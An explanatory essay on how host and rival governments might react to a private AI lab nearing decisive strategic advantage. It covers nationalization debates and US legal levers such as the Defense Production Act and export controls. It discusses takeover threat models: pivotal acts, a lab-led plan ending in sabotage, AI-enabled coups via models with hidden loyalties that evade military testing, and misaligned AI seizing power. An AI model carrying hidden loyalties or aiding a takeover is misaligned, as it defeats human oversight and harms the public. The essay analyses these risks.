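# How governments would respond to a private AI lab nearing decisive strategic advantage

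## Private labs, decisive advantage and the means governments have

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some people who study the field expect that one of these companies could become more powerful than any government. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and power large enough to impose its will on all rivals. A company nearing that position would alarm at least its host government (the government of the country where it is based) and rival states. The host government would see a private company about to outgrow its authority. Rival states would lose power whether the company kept the advantage or the host government took it over. No such case has occurred, so nobody knows how these governments would act, or whether the company could carry out a plan of its own before they stepped in. The evidence is indirect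 and comes from arguments, laws, historical precedents, forecasts, written scenarios, wargames and the record of what governments did to AI companies up to December 2026.

### When a lead becomes decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in the book *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. In Bostrom's account, the result is a "singleton", a permanent world order with a single decision-making agency. That definition is hard to apply to a real case, so the essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes a more usable test. Under this test, an actor has the advantage if it could, on its own, stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while continuing its own work, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so.

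Bostrom had treated having the power and being willing to use it as separate questions. If the test includes willingness, the same weapon can be decisive for one holder and worthless to another. The essay's example is a pathogen that would kill 99% of humanity and spare a chosen few, which a terrorist group might release but a democracy would not. The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs, are a harder case. Convergence Analysis, a group that writes on AI governance, says the United States then had a decisive strategic advantage, or at least the threat of one, which it might have used to keep every other country from building the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell urged it to do roughly that. But Albert Einstein pointed out that no military leader expected the Soviets to surrender without a ground invasion with heavy losses, so the advantage may have fallen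 short regardless of whether the United States was willing to use it.

A commercial lead is not a decisive strategic advantage, because a company can have the best-selling model and the highest revenue and still be unable to stop others from acting. A technical lead is not decisive either if rivals catch up before the leader can use it, and the leads of late 2026 look temporary in this way. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the leading US companies, which include his own, are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

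### How AI might produce such an advantage

The argument that a lead of months could turn into lasting power starts from automated AI research. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call it the "dominance doctrine". Once AI systems can do most or all of the work of improving AI, the supply of human experts no longer limits the pace, and each better system helps to build the next one sooner. Two projects accelerating in this way could stay the same number of months apart, but each month would bring more progress. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom they quote, thought that a lead of mere months could become the difference between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones. The gap in months also widens if the leader's AI speeds up research more than the follower's does.

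Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. People in the field disagree about how long it would last. If it took hours or weeks, the first project might be too far ahead to catch before a second one got going. If it took months or years, several projects would probably advance together, making a decisive lead for any one of them less likely.

Under the doctrine, the leader next turns its better AI into military force. Amadori and colleagues list cyberattacks that could disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, coordinated drone swarms, new weapons of mass destruction, and automated industries that can mass-produce all of these. The leader could then make its lead permanent by using threats or attacks to shut down every other AI programme.

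This second step is the weaker one. A new weapon takes energy, materials and physical experiments as well as intelligence, it may fail the first time it is used in war, and its secrets may leak. It also has to defeat nuclear retaliation, whether by stopping the victim's leaders from ordering it, by destroying their weapons first or by shielding the attacker's own population. Sam Winter-Levy, a sceptic whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed, regards a bid for dominance as a gamble even for a country whose AI gave it a 95% effective first strike, which would leave 50 of 1,000 warheads intact. He accepts that a very fast takeoff could create dangerous periods before other states had adapted. The whole argument also assumes that the people who build such a system can control it, since otherwise either nobody would hold the advantage or the AI would.

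A company could reach decisive strategic advantage before a state does, mostly because companies are already developing frontier AI. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, which only large corporations and states can afford. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind openly aim to build systems that exceed people at most mental tasks. Amadori and colleagues cite an Anthropic pitch to investors which predicted that the makers of the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Amodei's own figures for late 2026 do not yet show such a lead.

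A company would nevertheless be in a weaker position than a state with the same advantage. A state can gain from displaying a weapon, as nuclear powers do. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* contrasts this with an AI lab's secret drone swarm, which is valuable only while the state does not know about it. Such a capability cannot deter anyone, and its owner has to use it or lose it. The company's main asset, its trained model, is also easy to steal, because anyone who copies the weights (the numbers set by training) has the model without having paid for the training.

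### A plan that a company might follow

A lab-led exit is a plan in which a leading AI company (usually called a "lab" in the field), rather than a state, uses its lead to end the dangerous period of AI development. The rationale is that even if a careful company is first to build an AI far more capable than people and keeps it under control, a competitor may still build one that nobody controls. Being first and careful is therefore no protection unless someone also deals with the competitors.

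In the most extreme version, the company does this by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term "pivotal act" for it, and the methods discussed have included hacking competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their chips, and threats. The essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) argues against the idea. It says that a team planning against the rest of the world will find few partners and end up distrusting its own members. Competitors who hear of the plan from departing staff will fear for their safety and race harder. The essay adds that the company doesn't have to act alone, since it could show influential outsiders what its systems can do and let them regulate. One reader replied that this last point was the main disagreement, because people who favour a pivotal act do so out of doubt that outsiders would ever be persuaded. According to the essay,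 the leading labs of the time did not seem to support the idea.

The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes a milder and more detailed plan, "Plan C", which assumes that a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company keeps improving its models, under close control, until they are capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research, and then stops. It uses most of its lead to make those models trustworthy and competent at safety work, then deliberately hands them the management of what follows, including the design of their successors and the major strategic decisions. Some of the lead must remain at this point, because the AIs will still have competitors to deal with. They might give away a method for making AI safe, if competitors could adopt it without much sacrifice. They might instead outpace everyone, or the company might obtain regulation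 that binds its competitors. The last option listed is sabotage, which at the extreme means that the company takes over the world.

The roadmap recommends this plan for a company with limited resources, but predicts that real companies will do something much less reasonable. It also says that the plan's most likely outcome is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI with aims its makers did not intend.

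The plan depends on the company keeping its lead. If the company is six months ahead and intends to pause for five, it has one month to spare. A government that closed its data centres for a month, or moved its researchers to military work, would use up that margin. A rival that copied the weights on the first day of the pause would immediately have the same model, erasing most of the lead. The plan requires that nobody stop the company or steal its model, but it doesn't require governments to stay out altogether, and some intervention would help. Under the roadmap, the company would use part of its AI labour to persuade governments to slow the race, by demonstrating the risks and providing technology to verify international agreements.

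Even a company left undisturbed might have too short a lead. Lifland (2026), who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that bringing the risk very low would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks international coordination is probably necessary. If that is right, a plan like this one would at best make a very large risk somewhat smaller.

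In December 2026 the leading companies hold models stronger than those they sell. Their staff use these models inside the company, which the field calls internal deployment, and AI writes most of the companies' code and does a growing share of their research. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer think it safe to release the strongest internal models. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. By the end of November Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It had also decided, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into further capabilities, a rule that would have no use unless its models already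 did that kind of research.

### What governments can do

Most responses available to a government are much less forceful than seizure or war. The table lists the responses for each type of state, from mildest to most forceful.

| Who acts | Response | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Host government | Watch | It gathers information on the company's models and plans, for example by testing models, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does. |
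| Host government | Request | It asks the company to do something or hold off, and the company may lawfully refuse. |
| Host government | Contract | It pays for models or services and writes its conditions into the deal. |
| Host government | License | It forbids certain training or releases unless the company first obtains permission. |
| Host government | Compel | It orders the company to act or to stop, with penalties for disobedience. |
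| Host government | Own | It takes the company, or a share of it, into state hands. |
| Rival state | Spy | It secretly collects information or copies valuable material, above all model weights. |
| Rival state | Bargain | It offers something in return for limits on the project or a share of the benefits. |
| Rival state | Threaten | It announces harm that will follow if the project goes on. |
| Rival state | Sabotage | It damages the project by covert means, such as a cyberattack on a data centre. |
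| Rival state | Strike | It attacks the project's buildings or power supply with military force. |

Nationalization, the transfer of a company or its AI project into state ownership, is the most extreme option on the host government's list. Well before that point, a government can have control without ownership, meaning power over a company's decisions through contracts, licences, reviews, orders or pressure. Some authors call this soft nationalization. Governments can also skip milder measures. The US Defense Department gave Anthropic a $200 million contract in July 2025. After the company refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the department declared it a supply-chain risk. It had never before applied that measure to an American company, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

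It is unclear whether governments would go far up these lists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios. In the first, regulation stays about as light as it is now. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI itself and to control its development worldwide. In the third, states hold one another back with threats of sabotage. In the fourth, which Barnett and Scher favor, states agree on an international halt. Barnett and Scher had seen no credible account of how light regulation could last, because they expect governments to get more involved as AI gains military and economic importance. That is plausible, but it leaves open when governments would step in, which matters greatly for a company with a lead of a few months.

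People who talk about a government "taking control" of a lab tend to conflate who owns the company, who decides what it does, and who can stop it. Private shareholders could still own a company while the government decided when its training runs start and stop and received the finished model, which would be a national project without nationalization. A state could also hold shares and leave every decision to the managers. A rival state with no stake in the company or authority over it could still end the work by wrecking a data centre. When Anthropic delayed its training run, its own management made the choice and nobody outside prevented it. A lab-led exit requires management to keep that freedom until the plan is finished. Nationalization could end that freedom, but so could one binding order or one successful cyberattack, even if the shareholders and managers stayed the same.

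## The arguments: takeover, control without ownership, or a state that comes too late

Writers disagree about whether a company's managers would keep that freedom, mostly over timing. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge before any company gains a decisive strategic advantage. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke expect it to leave the companies privately owned and gradually increase its control over several years. Others think officials would notice too late, or that some of them would join the people they were supposed to restrain.

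### A government project by 2027 or 2028

Aschenbrenner used to work on the OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. He makes the prediction in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He calls it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a start-up develop superintelligence, by which he means AI much smarter than humans.

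Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of months in superintelligence could decide a war. He thinks a start-up cannot look after anything that powerful, because it cannot keep Chinese spies out without help from US intelligence agencies, competition will push it to hurry past safety problems, and its chief executive, whom nobody elected, would hold something like the nuclear button. He predicts that each year's models will be startlingly better than the last, and that sooner or later one will frighten people, perhaps by helping novices make bioweapons or by hacking critical systems on its own. Once leading scientists, executives and officials agree that superintelligence is close, he argues, Washington will treat it as it treated the atomic bomb. He expected the mood there to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, a government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence to exist by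 2030.

Aschenbrenner's national project would not require the government to seize or own the labs. The government might deal with them as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or set up a joint venture with them and the big cloud companies. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily", Congress would pay for the chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history, which is a stronger description than Aschenbrenner's text requires.

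Much of the argument explains why a government should want control. Aschenbrenner relies on Covid and the atomic bomb to address whether it would act in time. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The government was much slower to pursue the bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the committee that followed gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000, officials ignored a British report on the bomb for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

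Neither case fits a secretive company well. Covid was visibly filling hospitals, and the atomic scientists went to the government because they needed its money. A company that planned to act alone would already have money, and a reason to keep quiet. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects more generally that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Aschenbrenner regards a government project as inevitable but leaves its date open, and he concedes that officials might understand what is happening only in the middle of an "intelligence explosion", when AI is already rapidly improving AI. Even if he is right that the state always steps in, a lab could have carried out its plan by then.

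The essay's forecasts about technology have held up well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* article in which Stephen Witt lists several that came true: spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defence budget, Chinese spies target AI companies, and AI outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. That record has weakened Kannegieter's (2024) early complaint that the essay's short timeline rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

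The political forecast has come true only in part. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) records that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.) The White House's new Super Intelligence Force first met in October 2026, but *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026) describes its task as regulating AI without losing the American lead. The labs have not merged, and their researchers still work for private employers. Aschenbrenner also thought the discovery of Chinese infiltration was fairly likely to help set off the takeover. The spying has become public knowledge but has not had that effect.

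His deadline runs to the end of 2028, so the prediction has not failed, but he now expects the technology sooner. In a letter dated 24 November 2026, he told investors in his hedge fund that "full-on superintelligence" will arrive in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence’ in 2028* (Dina, 2026). The fund is betting on Anthropic, so he has a financial stake in such forecasts. If both of his dates held, a government project could start as late as 2028, the same year a private lab might build superintelligence.

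### One lever after another

Cheng and Katzke, writing for Convergence Analysis in 2024, start from nearly the same premises as Aschenbrenner. Private US labs lead the field, advanced AI will affect the balance of power between states, and the US government has prioritized military and technological superiority for decades. They conclude that the government will want control of frontier AI, but they disagree with Aschenbrenner about the means. They think a government can meet its national security needs without owning a lab or merging the labs into one project, and would fully nationalize them only as a last resort.

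They give several reasons. Policymakers believe that private competition put the United States ahead, so they would expect nationalization to lose that lead. Since the 1980s, American politics has moved towards private provision in many industries, and reversing that for AI would take a large ideological shift. The AI industry, with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, also looks nothing like nuclear physics in 1940. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion and had tightly integrated their AI work into the rest of their business. Nationalizing only the AI division would disrupt the parent company's plans, sharply lower its share price and provoke a huge legal fight.

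They expect a series of smaller steps, each of which Washington takes when some event seems to make it necessary. They sort the available levers into thirteen sets, each ranging from mild to severe.

| Lever | A mild form | A severe form |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Reports of key data and incidents | Government liaisons permanently inside the lab |
| Management | Government advisers to the leadership | Government choice of executives |
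| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of key teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports of training milestones | Ban on training above a set size |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | Government as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports of uses and misuse | Government control of all deployment |
| Computing power | Reports of chips and clusters | State ownership of major clusters |
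| Staff | Security clearances | Compulsory government employment |
| Research | Classification of some results | Government ownership of the intellectual property |
| Cybersecurity | Reports of security incidents | Simulated attacks by government agencies |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A switch that lets an agency shut a model down |
| Shares | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company |
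| Profits and tax | Limits on moving profits abroad | A cap on investors' returns |

Most of the levers in the table, even used together, would do little to stop a lab-led exit. Rules about customers and public uses don't constrain a company that keeps its best model to itself, and security clearances would probably help it by making theft harder. The levers that could stop an exit apply inside the company before release: permission for training runs, control of the computing clusters, a say over executives, and the shutdown switch.

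For the same reason, even weak measures can make the prediction count as true. One reader pointed out to Cheng and Katzke that most industries are subject to a good deal of regulation and nobody calls that nationalization, soft or otherwise. They agreed that the label does not fit many of the individual levers. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 article in The Cairo Review, concludes that "soft nationalization is already underway". Its main examples are reporting duties, voluntary testing, and a June 2026 executive order that rejects licensing but invites labs to give the government 30 days of access before a release. A company could comply with all of these and still complete an internal project.

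Another reader doubted the case against full nationalization, arguing that a government very worried about superintelligence would overcome the legal and economic obstacles. The price alone would probably not stop it. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, puts Anthropic's valuation at $380 billion in February 2026, and Congress approved trillions for Covid. In one of Cheng and Katzke's own illustrations, set in 2035, the government buys a biotech start-up because its AI makes it easy to design bioweapons.

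They answered that ownership would add little once the government controlled the uses that matter for national security. They also expected officials to take time, perhaps three to five years, to become as worried as AI safety researchers, and to try the milder levers in the meantime. That timeline is the premise most likely to fail, because three to five years from 2024 is 2027 to 2029, which includes the year when Aschenbrenner now expects superintelligence. If takeoff lasts months, the government may still be trying the milder levers when it needs the severe ones.

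The government might also skip steps. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* recounts that in February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to change Anthropic's terms of service. A few months later, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 because of a reported way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review describes officials, intelligence agencies, cloud providers and labs improvising that decision. It still expects an orderly escalation, from seeing what the labs have, to conditional permission, to classified work inside the labs, with outright takeover reserved for a crisis. But it thinks this could speed up if, for example, regulators learned late about a major capability jump. If the jump were large enough, harder controls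 would come too late to stop anyone.

Some advocates do want government ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for seizing the companies, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately proposed a government stake. But a state might not be able to run a lab after taking it. jhallard raises the problem of tacit knowledge, which people carry in their heads and never write down. If the researchers resigned, the government would have the buildings and weights but might not be able to build the next model. Grogan thinks a government could avoid depending on companies by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. By late 2026, however, the best of these trailed the leading closed models by some months, so they would not match a lab that had pulled ahead. These difficulties protect a lab only if the government wants its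 work to continue, since none of them would prevent a shutdown.

Aschenbrenner and his critics are closer than the word "nationalization" suggests. Both can imagine the state controlling the labs while private shareholders still own them. They disagree about whether the labs would merge into a single project and whether the state would take control suddenly or over years.

### Late, or captured

The belief that governments will respond too late dates from when many people in AI safety expected takeoff to last hours or weeks and assumed that nobody in power would be paying attention. Progress has been more gradual, and officials do pay attention, but a newer version of the argument applies even if they do. A new capability appears first inside a company. Officials learn of it only if the company shows them or somebody leaks it. They then have to believe it, agree on a response and find the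 legal power to act, while the company's automated research continues.

Herd (2025), in *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, describes talking to many people in AI safety who were certain that governments would not step in soon enough to matter, and to others who were just as certain that they would. Herd leans towards thinking governments would take control, and makes the best case that they would act in time. A government would need to do little at the start. A couple of officials could visit each lab, say that their bosses would like to follow its progress, and mention that nobody wants Congress involved. Herd thinks existing law on exporting military technology is broad enough that a lab would be foolish to refuse and go to court. The same officials could stay close until it was time to take formal control. National security staff are also likely to see the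 danger before elected politicians do, because watching for shifts in power is their job.

A company might try to avoid this by hiding its progress while claiming to comply, or by fighting in court. Herd thinks neither would work. The government has jurisdiction over the place where the lab's staff and leaders live, so takeoff would have to be quite fast for them to escape it, provided that "the full government is motivated to take control". The argument depends heavily on that condition, which fails if agencies disagree or the president likes the company. Herd also disclaims expertise in law or government and checked the legal points by asking chatbots. Still, something like the informal visits may have begun. According to The Cairo Review, AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access to advanced models and regular consultation before major launches, whether or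 not any rule requires it.

A late state response does the most harm if the lab can use the delay to put itself beyond the state's control. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how that could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, discusses the paper at length in a podcast interview, AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Their starting point is that seizing a country has always taken many people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the offices running, and if enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers would remove the need to persuade them. A handful of people, or even one person, could then take power in an established democracy if the AI obeyed them.

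This might happen in several ways. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. The leaders of an AI company could train their models to have a hidden loyalty that the army's tests would miss and that would affect the models' behavior only after the army deployed them. Or a few people in a lab or a ministry could keep the strongest model to themselves and use its skill at hacking, weapons design, planning and persuasion to build up power until nobody could resist them.

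One of Aschenbrenner's reasons for putting the state in charge is that he thinks the head of a private lab could plausibly stage a coup against the US government, without needing the staff's help because AI would already be doing most of their work. He notes that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but is held back by centuries-old laws, courts and habits, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. But these safeguards depend on people who can refuse, and the coup argument is about what happens when leaders no longer need those people. Moving a lab's AI into a single government project would take it away from one chief executive but might give one president exclusive access to it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend nearly the opposite. They say that several parties should have access to the most advanced systems, governments should buy AI for critical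 work from several independent suppliers, and auditors should search models for hidden loyalties.

Their argument also makes it harder to treat the host government as one actor with one interest. A president commands an army and a lab's leaders have the model, so each might have something the other lacks. If they cooperated, the government would respond quickly and with full information, but it would do so by joining in. The rest of the state, including courts, legislators and generals outside the circle, would act too late.

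The coup argument is weakest in explaining how a lab with a capable model would gain physical force. A lab has no army, so its leaders would have to build weapons, which takes factories and time, or wait until the armed forces depended on their AI. It would be hard to keep the plot secret for that long, as the leaks behind Mills's report on unreleased models suggest, though defenders of the argument can answer that automation leaves fewer people to leak. It is also doubtful that the plotters could control their own AI. They would have to trust it with weapons and decisions while excluding most humans, which would give an AI with its own aims an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. That risk is a reason for a prudent lab not to try, but it should not reassure the government much, because an attempt would be no easier to stop.

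### What argument alone cannot settle

Nobody can deduce from the logic of national security how fast a government would move. Aschenbrenner's own precedents range from a few weeks for Covid to more than two years for the atomic bomb. A lab that needed six months to finish its plan would fail if the government responded as quickly as it did to Covid, but succeed if it took as long as it did with the bomb.

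How much officials would know is just as uncertain. The Cairo Review notes that public reporting credits Amazon's cloud business with alerting officials to the problem in the Fable 5 dispute. That model had outside users, any of whom might have found the flaw. To learn about an unreleased model, officials would depend on the company, its suppliers, its staff or their own spies.

Even a quick and well-informed government might not want to stop the company. Cheng and Katzke expect the United States to avoid slowing its own AI research unless an agreement also binds China. Officials who learned that an American lab was close to decisive advantage might send it more chips, guard its data centres against sabotage and ask for a share in the result. If the lab had planned to use its lead for a long safety pause, its own government would press it to continue.

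## The law: what the US government may order a private AI company to do

Officials would need legal authority to order a lab to stop or speed up. Congress has passed no law for a private company close to decisive strategic advantage, so government lawyers would have to stretch statutes written for factories, exports, sanctions, patents and nuclear weapons. Under these statutes, the government could fairly easily keep foreigners from getting access to a model, but it would find it much harder to force the company to hand the model over.

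### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act originally had seven titles. In 1953 Congress dropped four of them, including Title II, the power to requisition property, as the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts. The president can still place orders with companies under Title I, spend money on production under Title III, and collect information and approve agreements between companies under Title VII. None of these titles includes the power to take over a company.

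The Defense Production Act is in force in early December 2026, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. A stopgap budget law (text on govinfo) extended the Act from its previous expiry date of 30 September. The president signed that law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has let the Act lapse before, from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the fighting in the Gulf War, and again in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot award new priority contracts, although Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* suggests that they can arguably still place orders under old ones.

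A pending House bill would renew the Act until September 2031 but narrow Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president could then use Title I only in a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This limit might not constrain a president much, since presidents declare national emergencies on their own authority. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill.

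Title I of the Defense Production Act could force a lab to act. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein examined it in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), after the defense secretary threatened to use it against the company. The government's safest power is to require a company to fill a defense order before anyone else's. An agency would then get the same model as every other customer, but sooner. Agencies routinely use this power, including for software.

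The president may also force a capable company to accept a contract, and may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers appropriate for national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during Covid. Otherwise it has hardly used the power since the 1950s, and courts have rarely reviewed it.

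The first dispute Rozenshtein raises is whether the Act can force a company to supply a product it doesn't make. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), have assumed that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly, and did not. The regulations partly support Baker, because a company may reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also wary of officials who claim vast powers based on vague wording.

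A court would then have to decide whether the government is demanding a new product. For example, the government might order Anthropic's model, Claude, without the contract terms that rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Because the weights would stay the same, the government could argue that it is ordering the existing product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells Claude to no one without them. Rozenshtein is not certain who would win, but he thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

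An order to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would be harder to defend, since a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act defines services to include developing critical technology. Anthropic could cite the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, one of which a New York magistrate judge rejected. But the FBI was relying on a weaker statute, so the comparison is limited.

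Presidents have delegated Title I to cabinet departments, so an order could go out within a day. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison. Rozenshtein therefore expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must also find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controlling a material's general distribution, so they would matter more for rationing chips across the country than for a single order to one lab.

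Title III lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. The government could use it to pay for a lab's chips or power supply and attach conditions, but the company can refuse the money. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million normally need an act of Congress, and a large training cluster costs far more than that. Recent spending shows how broadly a president can interpret national defense. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $1 billion fund that has gone towards coal plants, power lines and a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. On the same grounds, a president could easily justify funding an AI model that could win a war.

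Title VII lets officials demand information. President Biden used it in an order requiring AI companies to report on their training, safety tests and model weights. President Trump revoked that order, but officials still have the power, which also lets them inspect premises and records. Under the Act's wording, it lasts for two years after the rest of the Act expires. A company can ask a judge to narrow a demand, though courts usually give agencies broad discretion over what to ask. This power would shorten a government's reaction time more than any other in the Act, because officials could use it before they knew what a lab had.

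Title VII also covers voluntary agreements, which let competitors coordinate with government approval and give them a defense against antitrust claims. The president must first find that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense". Trump made this finding in a memorandum of 11 June 2026 about munitions and supply chains, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Labs could use such an agreement to merge their projects, as Aschenbrenner predicts, or to pause together. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that this part of the Act has no expiry date. But nobody can force a company to join an agreement, and the process is slow. FEMA's agreement with medical suppliers took until August 2020, five months into the pandemic.

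### Export controls by letter

Export controls are much faster. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. It can also inform a single company by private letter that certain exports now need a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these "is-informed" letters usually concern chips and chipmaking equipment bound for particular buyers in China. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that a letter does not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion article, calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" the administration had.

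The letter that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide in June 2026 went well beyond normal practice. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia, but the letter required a license for foreigners from every country.

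It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet is an export. The bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacks that power now. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce might answer that a foreign lab can train its own model on the replies to huge numbers of prompts, but Commerce's rules do not count potential access alone as a release of technology. Rozenshtein (2026) still considered the authority plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

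The government would have a stronger legal case with an unreleased model. Only staff use the model, and some of them handle the weights directly. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner access to weights probably releases technology, even inside the United States. A letter could therefore bar foreign researchers from the work, which might cripple a lab that employs many of them. The letter would not stop citizens and permanent residents from continuing, or the AI itself if it already did most of the research.

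A company has few arguments it can make in court. The 2018 law exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued 11 days after the June letter and argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its authority.

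### Sanctions, blacklists and secrecy

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most US sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the president can block dealings in any property in which a foreigner has an interest. An order can take effect as soon as the president signs it. "Interest" has a broad meaning here. In 2002, a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity because foreigners stood to benefit from them. Government lawyers might make a similar argument against a lab with foreign investors or customers.

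Using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to control a US AI company would strain the law. IEEPA does not let the president regulate purely domestic business, and it allows confiscation only from foreigners involved in an attack on the United States or in armed hostilities against it. It also exempts "informational materials", and an Anthropic customer has argued in a lawsuit that AI models and their outputs qualify. In 2026, the Supreme Court rejected a loose reading of IEEPA when it struck down most of the tariffs that Trump had based on it.

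Procurement law lets the Defense Department exclude a supplier if an adversary might use its products to sabotage or spy on military systems. The department makes this supply-chain risk finding itself, so it can move quickly, but courts disagree about how closely to check its reasons. A federal judge in California called the department's designation of Anthropic "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Four weeks later, a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the company's exclusion from the department's supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

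A designation takes business away from a company but cannot force it to do or stop doing anything. A lab about to use its lead might not care about losing military customers, but it would care if the designation led its cloud providers, which also sell to the Pentagon, to stop running its models.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency decides that disclosure would harm national security. Each order lasts up to a year in peacetime, officials can renew it, and the inventor can claim compensation. But the process starts with a patent application, and a lab that protects its methods as trade secrets doesn't file one.

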